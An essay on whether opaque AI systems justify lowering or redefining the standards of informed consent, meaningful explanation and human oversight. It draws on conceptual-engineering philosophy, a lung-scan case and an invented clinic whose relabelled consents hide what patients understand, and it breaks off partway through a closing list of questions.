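# Whether Opaque AI Should Change the Standards of Consent, Explanation and Human Oversight

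## What opaque AI is, and the three standards it strains

An AI system is opaque when people who need to know how it works, or why it gave a particular output, do not know. Opacity matters in ethics and law because three older standards, which an act must meet to be permissible, depend on somebody's understanding. Informed consent requires a patient to understand a treatment before agreeing to it. Meaningful explanation requires that people can learn the reasons for a decision about them, and human oversight requires a supervisor who can follow a system well enough to correct it. Many AI systems do not allow this understanding, and some philosophers, courts, regulators and companies have responded by changing what the standards require.

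Suppose a woman has a CT scan of her chest. A neural network, a program that learned from thousands of labelled scans by adjusting millions of internal numbers, marks a small spot in her left lung and gives it a high probability of cancer. Her radiologist would have waited three months and scanned again. The hospital's practice is to follow up high scores, so her doctor proposes a biopsy, in which a needle passes through the chest wall and occasionally collapses the lung. She asks why the score is so high. The doctor can tell her how often the program was right in trials, but not which features of this spot raised the score. A colleague who later reviews the case for the hospital has the image, the score and the biopsy result, but cannot check whether the score depended on the shape of the spot or on something irrelevant, such as the make of the scanner.

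Models do sometimes rely on misleading grounds of this sort. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, which a hospital could have used to send low-risk patients home. The most accurate model was an opaque neural network. A simpler model with readable rules, trained on the same data, rated patients with asthma as very low risk. These patients did die less often, but only because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and they kept it out of use. Testing it on the same hospital's records would not have exposed the mistake, because those records contained the same pattern. The researchers caught the problem because they happened to have a readable model as well.

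### Where opacity comes from

Most philosophers start from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Opacity is therefore relative, so the same network can be opaque to the patient and less so to its engineers, and what an engineer understood last year may no longer hold. But knowing all the relevant elements is a very demanding standard, which hardly anyone meets even for a car or an aspirin. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) treats opacity as a matter of degree, defining a system as opaque to someone to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. This definition suits patients and supervisors better because it lets us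 ask how much understanding is enough.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) sorted opacity by its source so that people could match each kind to a remedy. One source is secrecy, as when the company that sells the scan reader treats its training data and code as trade secrets, or the hospital doesn't mention that a program was involved. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls opacity "shallow" when only the users are uninformed and the party in power could find a justification if it wanted to. Disclosure to the public, or only to an auditor, remedies this kind of opacity.

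Disclosure does not help when a system is opaque because people lack the expertise to understand it, which Burrell called technical illiteracy. The radiologist could have the full code and learn nothing from it. The remedy in this case is training, or an independent engineer who reads the code for the hospital.

Complexity is harder to deal with because it affects engineers too. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people with all the necessary skill may still be unable to examine a model because it has too many connections and weights. Burrell traced the deeper problem to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation across a huge number of dimensions and the scale at which people reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a study of AI and the doctor-patient relationship, calls this "cognitive mismatch". A radiologist thinks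 in terms of ragged edges, density and growth, and the network's internal quantities need not correspond to any of these. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) uses Humphreys's later term for the problem, "representational opacity", the idea that the features a machine constructs may have no clear meaning for scientists in the field. Seeing more of the computation does not necessarily help. Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, argues that many explanation methods make the calculation more visible but leave largely unresolved what the network has learned.

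Volume alone can have the same effect on an institution as on a person. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which classifies opacity from the point of view of regulators, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, where more than 1,250 devices overwhelm the agency's capacity to review them. Sorting the devices by priority helps the agency cope but does not close the gap between their number and its capacity.

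The last source is change. As Müller notes, the patterns in a learning system shift when new data or feedback comes in. Even a program that reads scans and stays fixed in daily use changes when its maker updates it, and the trials the doctor cited to the patient may then describe a version the hospital no longer uses. Change also creates a separate problem for people who consented before it happened.

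Humphreys thought that no one could remove some kinds of opacity. He called a process essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its relevant elements. He held that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, since no person or group can examine every step. He also granted that if mathematicians found exact solutions to the equations behind a simulation, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. So the impossibility applies to one way of computing an answer, and a better way might avoid it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, contends that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limits of the people involved.

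Müller's "deep opacity" concerns data. An analyst can know what a particular method reveals about a dataset, but not what future methods might reveal, or what might emerge when someone combines it with another dataset. Companies and agencies have released databases they believed were anonymous, and others have then found ways to identify the people in them. Müller concludes that nobody can give informed consent to the use of such data, because being informed would mean knowing at least the main implications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* mentions deep and essential opacity together, but they are different problems. A mind that could follow every computation would understand Humphreys's simulations, but it would still have to guess what future methods will reveal about existing data.

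Essential opacity in Humphreys's sense strains the three standards less than it first appears to. The woman with the spot on her lung needs a true summary at a level that bears on her choice, rather than every multiplication the system performs. Her doctor and the reviewer need the same.

Whether anyone can supply true summaries depends on mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out what a network's internal parts do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) surveyed the field and found many behaviours still unexplained. Methods that need little computing power give only a coarse understanding, and those fine enough to trace a computation can need more than is practical for frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Most detailed successes concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability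 for Neural Networks* (2026). Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. The most hopeful news came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons, the basic units, of the language model GPT-2 XL. He now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, put the share near 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's essay defines a single meaning too loosely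 and doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete picture this way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *I Can See Everything* that the old and new percentages are not comparable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several standard methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. Researchers can now name many parts of a large model and explain some of what it does, but they cannot yet guarantee that an explanation of a particular output is true and complete.

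Opacity that may be temporary is a weaker reason to change a standard than opacity that will last. Secrecy lasts as long as the law and the contract allow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* treats secrecy and overloaded review as features of the information environment or of how governments have arranged oversight, so changing the arrangement changes what overseers can see. Opacity caused by complexity may also shrink, but nobody knows how fast. A program that reads scans is usually far smaller than a frontier language model, so the resources needed to explain it are probably less of an obstacle, though the doubts about false explanations still apply. But the woman has to decide about her biopsy this month, and better tools in the future won't help her do that. That seems to favour interim rules over new definitions wherever the opacity looks temporary.

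### Informed consent

Consent to treatment has five parts. The doctor discloses the relevant facts, and the patient understands them, is free from coercion and manipulation, is competent to decide, and authorises the treatment. The purpose is to let people decide what happens to their own bodies, according to their own values, and to protect them from deception and force.

Opacity has little effect on competence or freedom from pressure. It limits disclosure, because doctors cannot pass on what they do not know, and this in turn limits the patient's understanding. The woman can still understand what the needle does, how often it collapses a lung and what waiting three months would involve, but not why the spot in her lung got a high score. The main dispute about consent and opaque AI is how much that missing explanation matters.

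In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two meanings of informed consent that people often confuse. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which someone with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorises a professional to do something. The second is whatever the rules of a legal system or institution count as valid consent. Either can occur without the other. A patient who signs a form without reading it has given valid consent under many hospitals' rules but has not autonomously authorised anything. A fifteen-year-old may fully understand an operation and authorise it, but the law may still require a parent's signature.

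The distinction matters once AI enters the clinic. A hospital can quickly rewrite its rules for valid consent, but no rule can make a patient understand. Faden and Beauchamp used autonomous authorisation as the benchmark for judging the rules, while accepting that rules must also be workable and fair to the professionals who follow them. One can therefore defend a looser rule as the best a hospital can manage, while admitting that some of the resulting consent is not autonomous authorisation and so is not informed in both senses.

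### Meaningful explanation

A meaningful explanation gives a person affected by a decision reasons they can use. It has to be true of the decision, understandable to them, and detailed enough to act on.

Vaassen argues that people need explanations to plan. Suppose a program rejects a job application because the references are weak. An applicant who learns this can predict that similar jobs are out of reach for now and find better referees, rather than trying again blindly. The explanation is often more valuable beforehand, to someone deciding whether to apply at all. Vaassen claims that people need such explanations even when the program is accurate and fair. If a second program double-checked every rejection, applicants would still not know how to shape their lives around the decisions. Explanations also help people contest mistakes, a separate purpose that other kinds of checking could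 partly serve.

A standing objection, which Vaassen attributes to Zerilli and colleagues, is that human decision-makers are just as opaque, and we don't ask for brain scans to explain their decisions. Vaassen accepts this and uses it to decide how detailed an explanation of AI must be. A hiring committee can say that an applicant's references were unconvincing, and an explanation of a program's output can be equally coarse, provided it identifies factors whose change would have changed the result. Such an explanation still gives causes rather than reasons. Müller holds that people who ask why they were refused a credit card want a justification, and a list of what moved the score is not yet one.

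The same explanation can be adequate in one setting and useless in another. Sullivan compares COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending and has been used in US sentencing and parole decisions, with an imaginary program that scores the risk of cancer. Sullivan treats both as relying on a person's postcode. A doctor who says that a patient qualifies for extra cancer screening because of where the patient lives has given a good explanation, especially if an old toxic waste site is nearby. A judge who denies parole by citing the crime rate of the prisoner's neighbourhood has not, since the prisoner can fairly reply that other people's behaviour is irrelevant. Sullivan also shows that an explanation can serve a bad purpose. If a shop explains its recommendations in order to make customers trust it, the best explanation for that purpose is the one that raises trust, even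 if it is false.

This is a reason for care with post hoc explanations, which a second method produces after the fact and which approximate a model instead of reporting how it actually works. A coloured patch over the suspicious part of a scan may reassure everyone in the room but may not tell them why the score was high. The woman also needs an explanation for a different purpose than the job applicant does. She cannot improve the spot on her lung, so an explanation helps her mainly by letting her, or a doctor she trusts, judge whether to believe the score in her case.

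### Human oversight

Human oversight puts a person in a position to understand a system, question it and stop it. Understanding it means knowing what it is good at, where it fails and how to read its output. Questioning it takes time, information from an independent source and a willingness to disagree. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, weakens that willingness. Stopping the system takes authority and a working means of doing so before the harm occurs. Oversight is meant to catch errors and to keep somebody answerable for the result. Müller describes the second aim modestly, as the hope that people who use AI can explain the decisions they based on it, rather than an expectation that the AI will justify itself.

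In the scan case, opacity most affects the radiologist's ability to question the program. A radiologist who thinks the spot is harmless gets only a number from the program, and cannot find out whether it responded to something she missed. If she always defers to the number, she provides no oversight, and if she always overrules it, she gets no use from it. Good oversight requires judging when to trust the program, and knowing its reasons would have helped with that. Opacity has less effect on the ability to stop the program. A hospital that counts errors across a thousand scans can withdraw a bad program without knowing why it went wrong, although that comes too late for some of those patients.

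### Four ways to respond

When a system cannot meet a standard, an institution can keep the standard and reject the system, as the pneumonia researchers did with their most accurate model. It can lower the standard, keeping its content but requiring less. For example, a hospital might count consent as informed once the patient knows that software read the scan. It can reconceive the standard, changing its content while claiming to serve the same purpose. Huq (2020), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of the right to a human decision that others want. Or the institution can add a new concept beside the old one. A hospital could reserve "informed consent" for patients who can learn the grounds of a recommendation, and record something like "agreement to rely" for everyone else.

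Refusal is the only one of the four options that leaves the concepts unchanged, but it means some patients go without a tool that would have found their cancer. The other three are forms of conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision, replacement or invention of concepts. They require asking what else the change disrupts, what people can no longer know, and whether the standard still serves its purpose.

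In practice it can be hard to tell whether an institution has lowered a standard or reconceived it. Suppose the hospital decides that the woman is sufficiently informed once she knows the program's error rate for spots like hers. If understanding matters because it lets her weigh risks, she knows enough, and arguably the hospital has not lowered the standard. But if it matters because it lets her judge whether the recommendation fits her own case, she knows less than the standard used to require, and redescribing the standard does not change that.

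## Three questions to ask before changing a concept

The quickest argument for changing the standards starts from the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Philosophers usually trace this principle, that "ought" implies "can", to Kant. If no doctor can find out why a program gave the spot on the woman's lung a high score, no doctor has a duty to tell her why, and a standard that demands the explanation has to change.

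This misreads informed consent, which sets a condition on treating people. A doctor who wants to treat a patient on some basis must first make sure the patient understands enough about it. A doctor who can't do that can still meet the condition by not going ahead, so the standard doesn't oblige doctors to explain every program in existence. Similarly, a driver who can't see the road in thick fog is still bound by the rule that drivers must see where they are going, so he has to pull over.

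The difference is in logical scope. Let U stand for using a system and E for explaining it. People who argue from "ought implies can" read the standard as "if U, then there is a duty to E". On that reading, the duty to explain applies once the hospital uses the system, and it lapses because nobody can carry it out. The standard makes better sense as "there is a duty that (if U, then E)", where the duty covers the whole conditional. A hospital can always comply with that by not using the system. So if explaining the system is impossible, the hospital has a duty not to use it, which is not what the argument's defenders wanted to show.

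The principle does count against some standards. If consent required patients to know the full chemistry of every drug, hospitals could hardly treat anyone. A standard that rules out almost all medicine is badly drawn, but that objection doesn't apply to a standard that rules out one way of reading scans when radiologists can still read them another way.

Leaving a system unused can also breach a different duty. Suppose the program finds cancers that radiologists miss. The hospital owes its patients both good care and an explanation, and it cannot provide both. "Ought implies can" shows at most that the two duties cannot both hold in full, not which should give way. Defenders of a looser rule must therefore weigh the lives it would save against what patients would lose. An institution may also have caused its own inability to explain. A bank that cannot explain its decisions because it signed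 a contract forbidding it to inspect its supplier's code still has a duty to explain them, just as a debtor who gambles the money away still has to repay it.

A good excuse for not meeting a standard is not a reason to redefine it. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die. Some lawyers call this "implied consent", but the surgeon is allowed to operate because it is an emergency, not because the patient agreed. If the surgeon writes "emergency, operated without consent", the word "consent" keeps its meaning and anyone who later reads the file learns what happened.

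### What a concept is for

Whether to go further and redefine the word is a question for conceptual ethics, the study of which concepts we should use and why. Alexis Burgess and David Plunkett named the subject in 2013, but the philosopher Sally Haslanger had already asked its central question in 2000. Writing about our terms for gender and race, in a passage Simion (2018) quotes in *The 'Should' in Conceptual Engineering*, she asked: "What is the point of having these concepts?" She wanted to know what tasks the concepts help people carry out, whether they are effective tools for our legitimate purposes, and, if not, which concepts would serve those purposes better. The purposes have to be legitimate because a concept of consent that treats every signature as proof of understanding is a very effective tool for an institution that wants to avoid lawsuits.

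Changing a concept can be right. Sterken (2019) points out in *Linguistic Interventions and Transformative Communicative Disruption* that for centuries people did not use "rape" for a husband's assault on his wife, and had no word for sexual harassment at work. The wider use of "rape" strengthened a standard of consent, because marriage no longer counted as a wife's agreement.

A concept doesn't have to be faulty before anyone may change it. Most proposals in the field start from a defect, such as an inconsistency or a harmful social effect, but Simion finds this too limited. Giving money to charity can be right simply because it makes things better, whether or not it repairs a moral fault. By the same reasoning, a hospital revising its idea of consent needn't show that the old idea was defective, but it does need to show that the new one is better. The theories below disagree about what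 "better" means.

### What the change disrupts

Concepts work in groups, so a change to one interferes with others. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, distinguish three ways in which a new technology can upset a set of concepts: gaps, overlaps and misalignments. In a gap, people have no concept that fits the new thing. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) gives the example of artificial wombs. If doctors could one day take a baby out of one after forty weeks, "giving birth" would not quite describe it. In an overlap, two competing concepts seem to fit. Whether a person and a companion robot could love each other depends on whether love is a matter of loving behaviour or of what goes on inside, and companies that make such robots would profit if everyone accepted the behavioural concept.

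In a misalignment, the concept is easy to apply but works against the values of the people who use it. Hopster and Löhr's example is a dispute from 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter warning of "digital minds" that nobody could control. Critics at the DAIR Institute, which studies the harms of AI, replied that such language credits software with agency and draws attention away from the companies that ought to answer for it. Misalignments are hard to notice because people can still use the concept without difficulty.

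People can disagree about which of these they are facing, as Hopster et al. admit. If a patient knows the risks of a treatment but not the grounds for recommending it, one observer will complain that we have no word for this condition, and another that "informed" and "uninformed" both seem to fit. A third will say that hospitals have long accepted signatures from people who understood very little, and that AI has only made an old misalignment harder to ignore. The diagnosis influences the remedy, since a new term looks natural for a gap, but the better response to a misalignment may be to insist on what the old term was supposed to mean.

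*What is conceptual disruption?* (Marchiori and Scharp, 2024) offers a sharper test. Its theory is based on constitutive principles, which are claims that people who use a concept take for granted and expect others to take for granted. If somebody sincerely denies such a claim, that is some evidence, though not conclusive, that they mean something else by the word. For example, someone who denies that dogs are animals probably isn't talking about dogs. A constitutive principle can be false. Everyday talk of time presupposes that two events either happen together or don't, regardless of the observer. Physicists have shown otherwise, but the everyday concept still works for purposes such as catching a train.

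Marchiori and Scharp use these principles to distinguish conceptual disruption from conceptual change. Disruption interrupts the normal functioning of a concept, a cluster of related concepts, or a whole conceptual scheme. Conceptual change happens when people add a concept, drop one, or alter a constitutive principle, and a concept with different principles is a different concept. This helps distinguish lowering a standard from reconceiving it. One constitutive principle of informed consent seems to be that the patient understands, in substance, what they are agreeing to. If an administrator said that a patient had given informed consent but had no idea what the surgeon was going to do, most listeners would suspect that the administrator meant "signed the form". A hospital that accepts somewhat less understanding has lowered the standard, while one that accepts none has started using a different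 concept under the same name.

Redefining a concept also tends to leave out something people still need a word for. In the late 1990s and early 2000s astronomers found many objects like Pluto beyond Neptune, which clashed with the assumption that there are only a few planets. In 2006 they voted to reserve "planet" for bodies that have cleared their orbits of debris. That resolved the conflict but left Pluto and its neighbours without a name, so the astronomers also introduced "dwarf planet". Similarly, if hospitals decided that "informed consent" required only knowledge of risks, people would still care whether patients knew the grounds for a recommendation, and they would need a new phrase for patients who did.

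How urgent is the change? Marchiori and Scharp grade disruptions by how much pressure they create to change a concept. A disruption is mild when everyone knows that no existing concept fits, as when astronomers needed the word "exoplanet" for planets around other stars. It is moderate when people can make do with a combination of existing words, as they did with "dignity", "liberty" and "confidentiality" before they had "privacy". It is severe when the available concepts contradict each other, so that no combination works even temporarily. Their example is the patient on a ventilator who seemed both alive and dead until doctors adopted the concept of brain death. The problem with consent and opaque systems looks moderate. "Informed about the risks but not about the reasons" is clumsy, but it isn't a contradiction, and a doctor can write it down today. Institutions therefore have time to consider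 a new definition properly, and cannot fairly claim that they are unable to describe their patients with the existing words.

Changing a concept affects what people believe through the inferences they draw from it. In *Do socially disruptive technologies really change our concepts or just our conceptions?* (2023), Löhr recommends looking at changes in a network of related concepts instead of asking whether any single concept has changed. When people hear that a patient gave informed consent, they conclude that she knew the main risks, that nobody deceived her, and that she bears some responsibility for going ahead. A judge may conclude that she has a weaker claim against the hospital. If someone changes the definition of consent but people keep drawing these inferences, the change alters what they believe about the patient.

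Such an edit can go unnoticed. Löhr stipulated in an earlier paper that conceptual disruption leads to uncertainty about how to classify things, but Marchiori and Scharp doubt that it always does. Astronomers were never unsure whether exoplanets were planets in the old sense. Uncertainty can also occur without conceptual disruption. In 2011, physicists were briefly unsure whether some neutrinos had outrun light, but the cause was a badly attached cable. If a hospital announces that a signature now counts as informed consent, its staff may feel no uncertainty, since a signature is much easier to recognise than understanding. Their confidence is therefore poor evidence that the change has disrupted nothing.

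Another worry is that the old word now names a different thing. *Do you value topic continuity* (Huetter Almerigi, 2024) examines the view of Herman Cappelen, a leading theorist of conceptual engineering, that people are talking about the same topic when they treat each other as doing so. That view suits a debate in which both sides know that a definition is in dispute better than it suits a consent form, because the patient doesn't know that the hospital's lawyers have changed the meaning. Simion adds that a family who decide to use "deer" for a cup of tea have not engineered the concept of deer. Following the philosopher Patrick Greenough, Simion also holds that a totalitarian government has not succeeded in changing a concept if people use the word as instructed only because they are afraid. A hospital that redefines consent on its own forms may be in the same position as the family, because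 patients, and probably judges, go on using "consent" to mean what they meant before.

Whether a concept is worth having is a separate question from whether somebody may introduce it. Löhr argues in *Linguistic Interventions and the Ethics of Conceptual Disruption* (2022) that good moral or epistemic reasons for a change of meaning are not enough to justify pushing for it if the change is socially and conceptually disruptive. Gibbons warns in *Conceptual Engineering and the Dynamics of Linguistic Intervention* that attempts to introduce a better concept can also produce the opposite of what the reformers wanted. A hospital might be right that "agreement to rely" describes many patients better than "informed consent" does, but wrong to swap the phrases overnight without telling anybody. A committee could also introduce a bad concept after long consultation.

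### What people can no longer know

A change that disrupts little may still leave people knowing less, and Simion thinks this is enough to rule it out. Simion's Epistemic Limiting Procedure allows people to revise a concept if and only if they have all-things-considered reason to revise it and the revision causes no epistemic loss. Epistemic loss occurs when people can no longer know, or tell apart, things they could before the change.

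Simion's main example is the concept of deer, which we are to suppose marks out a real biological group. Up to 90 per cent of roe deer die in their first year. Hunting and conservation laws treat all deer alike, so hunters kill more roe deer than they would if the law singled them out. A second case is meant for readers who think this is a reason to stop counting roe deer as deer. In it, excluding red deer from the concept would somehow lengthen the lives of bumblebees, which pollinate crops, and so bring economic gains. Simion expects us to agree that this is no reason to conclude that red deer are not deer.

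The explanation comes from a debate about reasons of the wrong kind. If a demon threatens to punish you unless you desire a cup of mud, you have an excellent reason to desire it, if you can, but the threat does not make the mud desirable. Similarly, if somebody offers you a million dollars to believe, against all the evidence, that a certain man is not bald, the offer is not evidence that he has hair. The function of beliefs is to represent the world, so only evidence counts towards whether a belief is a good one. Simion holds that concepts have the same function and that the same restriction applies. Likewise, a sharp knife is good as a knife even when a blunt one would be safer. On this view, people would be permitted to adopt a less accurate concept if millions of lives depended on it, but doing so would not improve the concept.

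A deployer's convenience has no bearing on whether people are informed, just as the million dollars has no bearing on the man's hair. Suppose a clinic stops checking what its patients understand because each check takes ten minutes and the waiting list is long. The time saved makes it attractive to count more patients as informed, but it doesn't make any more of them informed. The clinic can answer that a shorter waiting list saves lives, which is a much better reason than its own comfort. But that is a reason to treat people sooner with less checking, which the clinic could do and defend openly without describing the patients as informed.

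An institution might object that "consent" on its forms is an administrative term, and that doctors and philosophers can keep the richer concept for other occasions. Simion considers a parallel proposal, that biologists keep one concept of deer while lawmakers use another, and gives three replies. First, a concept can remain defective even where it is useful, as a belief formed by wishful thinking remains defective even if it helps a sick person live longer. Second, accuracy and advantage can conflict again within a single setting, since people want to find things out in every setting. Third, using a word differently in one setting may not amount to changing the concept. The second reply is the strongest here, because an administrator has to find out whether the clinic's explanations are working, and so needs to know who understood them.

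Simion makes a concession, however, that matters for consent and oversight. On a view associated with the philosopher John Searle, language partly creates social things such as money and marriage. If so, changing the concept of such a thing also changes the thing, so the new concept cannot misrepresent it. Simion accepts that the second condition then excludes almost nothing. Simion says that we should change the concept and the institution of money merely to improve the price of tomatoes in New York, provided that the change is best all things considered. It would not be best if it caused poverty in three small countries or if the effort were better spent elsewhere.

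Consent and oversight are partly things of this sort. Valid consent, in Faden and Beauchamp's institutional sense, is whatever the rules make it, so a clerk who follows those rules cannot record it wrongly. A legislature can likewise make someone a system's official overseer by appointing them. But whether a patient understands a risk, or an overseer can notice an error, is a fact about that person's mind and abilities, and a concept can hide it. Simion's concession therefore covers only the institutional sense of each word. When one word has both senses, a change that is harmless in the institutional sense may hide what people need to know about a person's understanding or abilities.

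Podosky (2018), in *Ideology and normativity*, objects that people who revise concepts are sometimes right to aim at epistemic loss. Oppressive ideas can help create the conditions they describe, so a reformer who wants a fairer world must begin with a concept that does not yet fit the facts. Podosky would permit a loss where the new concept can influence the world and so make itself accurate, and distinguishes this temporary mismatch from a loss that the concept's effects will not repair. As Isaac reports it in *Post-Truth Conceptual Engineering*, the amended condition is that there be no "all-things-considered epistemic reason to refrain" from the change.

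This amendment could help a hospital that names a radiologist "overseer" of a program before she has the time or the authority to do the work. If the title leads managers to give her both, the description becomes true. Whether that will happen is an empirical question, and it is fair to ask the hospital how it expects the title to have that effect, and by when. The amendment is much less useful to someone who wants to call an unexplained decision explained, because the new label gives nobody any more information about the decision and probably weakens the incentive to look for some.

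Isaac goes further and argues that epistemic standards are the wrong ones for ideological concepts. Take a sexist idea of women as natural carers, in an economy where women earn on average 15 per cent less than men. When a couple with a child need one parent to work less, they lose less money if the woman does it, so she usually does, and the idea confirms itself. Isaac thinks reformers should attack the power of such a concept instead of debating its accuracy. He assumes the social theory behind this example without defending it, and he accepts that accuracy matters for scientific concepts. Consent falls between the two kinds of concept, because it describes something about a patient's mind and also gives patients power over their doctors. Isaac's approach at least adds a useful check on who gains power when the definition changes.

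On a more moderate view, epistemic losses count against changing a concept, but gains of other kinds can outweigh them. This seems closer to how people reason about most things, and it allows a large enough benefit to justify a slightly cruder concept. It also matters who bears the loss and whether the loss destroys the evidence needed to judge the trade-off. When a clinic relaxes its idea of consent, the clinic saves time, but patients lose the assurance that somebody checked their understanding. If the clinic also stops recording who understood, it cannot later find out how much understanding it gave up.

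Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, argues that broadening a concept such as sexual harassment does little to limit our ability to talk about its varieties, because speakers can come up with narrower terms such as "street harassment" or "workplace harassment". Robert Morgan, an ethicist at Leeds, is more worried, and compares rapid shifts in words such as "gaslighting" to having a rug pulled away, according to the University of Leeds' *Language change harms ability to communicate and understand*. Kitsik is probably right about conversation, where two doctors can easily say that a patient signed without understanding. But if a database has only one box for consent, nobody can later tell from a tick whether the patient understood.

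### Whether the standard still does its job

Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, rejects Simion's starting point that concepts exist to represent the world. Queloz thinks judging a concept is more like designing a game than playing one. A player should decide whether she is losing from the position on the board, however unfair the rules are, but the game's designers can and should care about fairness. Even "deer" serves hunters, cooks and storytellers as well as biologists, and moral and legal concepts mostly help people coordinate and regulate how they treat one another. On this view, a nurse judging whether a patient has understood should look only at the patient, while the committee that writes the hospital's rule for such judgments may also consider waiting lists.

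Even so, the committee can't write whatever it likes. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, asks why people should let a newly engineered concept guide their lives, and finds that precision and consistency are not enough. Wittgenstein remarked that a razor blade is no help to someone who asked for a bread knife, even though it is sharper. Likewise, an auditor can verify a signature in a second, but that doesn't make it a substitute for understanding. Queloz's main example is a debate between Ronald Dworkin and Bernard Williams about liberty. Dworkin wanted to define liberty so that it could never conflict with equality. Williams replied that people care about not being in someone else's power, and that redefining a word will not make them stop. The definition would only hide a real conflict from them. In the same way, defining consent so that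 fast treatment never conflicts with informing patients would not remove the conflict.

To work out whether a concept serves a need, Queloz proposes building a "need matrix", a simple model of why certain people need a certain concept. It has three inputs: the users' concerns (co), their capacities (ca) and their circumstances (ci). Together they generate a conceptual need N for a concept F:

⟨co, ca, ci⟩ → N for F

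Once we state the concern, capacities and circumstances behind a concept, a critic can check whether they are true of the people in question, whether they would create the need the concept is meant to meet, and whether we endorse the concern on reflection. For informed consent, the concern might be that patients don't want others to act on their bodies on terms they haven't accepted. Patients can follow a plain account of risks and alternatives but not a textbook, and doctors know more than patients do and have interests of their own.

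We can also use the model to change one input at a time and see whether the need remains. Opaque AI changes the circumstances, because the doctor now knows less too. The patient still cares what others do to her body, and she can still follow a plain account. But the doctor now has different things to tell her that would be useful, including that nobody in the room knows why the score is high. So she still needs a concept of consent that involves understanding, though she may need to understand something different. The need would disappear if patients stopped minding what others did to their bodies, but no one proposes that.

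Queloz can also explain what is wrong with a concept that an institution shapes for its own benefit. A party that only wants to win elections does need electoral boundaries drawn in its favour. We object because the people who draw them that way show no concern for fair elections, which the rest of us care about. Every concept of consent likewise serves several people. A definition that protects the hospital from complaints meets a need that counts for something, since few people would practise medicine if every disappointed patient could sue. But a definition that serves only that need is gerrymandered, because it ignores the needs of everyone else who relies on the concept.

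Hopster and Löhr argue that when a technology disrupts our concepts, the main aim is usually to adapt them, so that they keep working in new conditions, rather than to improve them. They compare concepts before the technology, during the confusion it causes, and after people have adjusted. The adjusted concepts are better than the confused ones but not necessarily better than the originals. Hopster and Löhr also count preserving a concept as a form of adaptation. By this measure, a new standard of consent need not be better than the old one was in the old conditions. Having several points of comparison also makes it easy to choose a flattering one. A hospital can truthfully report that its new definition of consent ended months of argument among the staff, even if patients understand less than they did before the program arrived.

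A concept can change form and still do the same job. Hopster et al. borrow John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the conceptions that give it a precise interpretation. A conception of consent suited to surgery may need revising before it suits a change to a computer program, and the revised conception can still serve the purpose of consent. The test is whether it gives comparable protection to the people the old one protected.

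### A thousand signatures

In an invented example, a clinic treats 1,000 patients a year for the same condition, and all of them sign the consent form. Before treatment, a nurse asks each patient to state the main risk, and 300 can. The clinic counts only these 300 as having given informed consent so far, and sends the other 700 back for another talk with the doctor. Then it revises its concept of informed consent so that a signature is enough, stops the nurse's check, and records 1,000 consents.

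The patients' understanding has not changed, but the recorded share of informed patients has risen from 30 to 100 per cent. An insurer or judge who still takes "informed consent" to mean that the patient knew the main risk will be wrong about 700 people in every 1,000. The clinic will record 1,000 consents next year whether a better leaflet raises the number who can state the risk to 600 or staff cuts reduce it to 100. If the main risk occurs in 2 per cent of cases, about 14 of the 20 patients affected will probably have been unable to name it when they signed, and their files will look the same as those of the other 6.

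For Simion this is a clear case of epistemic loss, even if the clinic's own rules now make it true that 1,000 patients gave valid consent. Podosky's amendment does not justify the change, because the revised concept does not lead patients to understand more. On the moderate view the clinic may weigh its gains against this loss. At ten minutes a patient, it saves about 167 hours of nursing a year, besides the doctors' time. But those hours come from dropping the check, and the clinic would save just as many if it recorded "signed, understanding not checked". The new definition adds only the appearance that 1,000 patients were informed. The nurse could still question 100 patients chosen at random, which would take about 17 hours and estimate the share who understand to within about nine percentage points.

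The old rule also sent 700 people back to the doctor, and some of them will have learned the risk or changed their minds as a result. Defenders of the revision can fairly answer that many of the 700 trust their doctor, have better uses for their time than passing a nurse's test, and would be worse off if the clinic delayed their treatment. Perhaps the clinic should treat them without another conversation. If so, "asked the doctor to decide" would be a more accurate record for them than "gave informed consent", and the clinic could notice if the number of such patients began to grow.

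Anyone who proposes to change a standard, whether by lowering it or by reconceiving it, should be able to answer three questions:

1. What else does the change disrupt?
2. What can people no longer know, or no longer tell apart?
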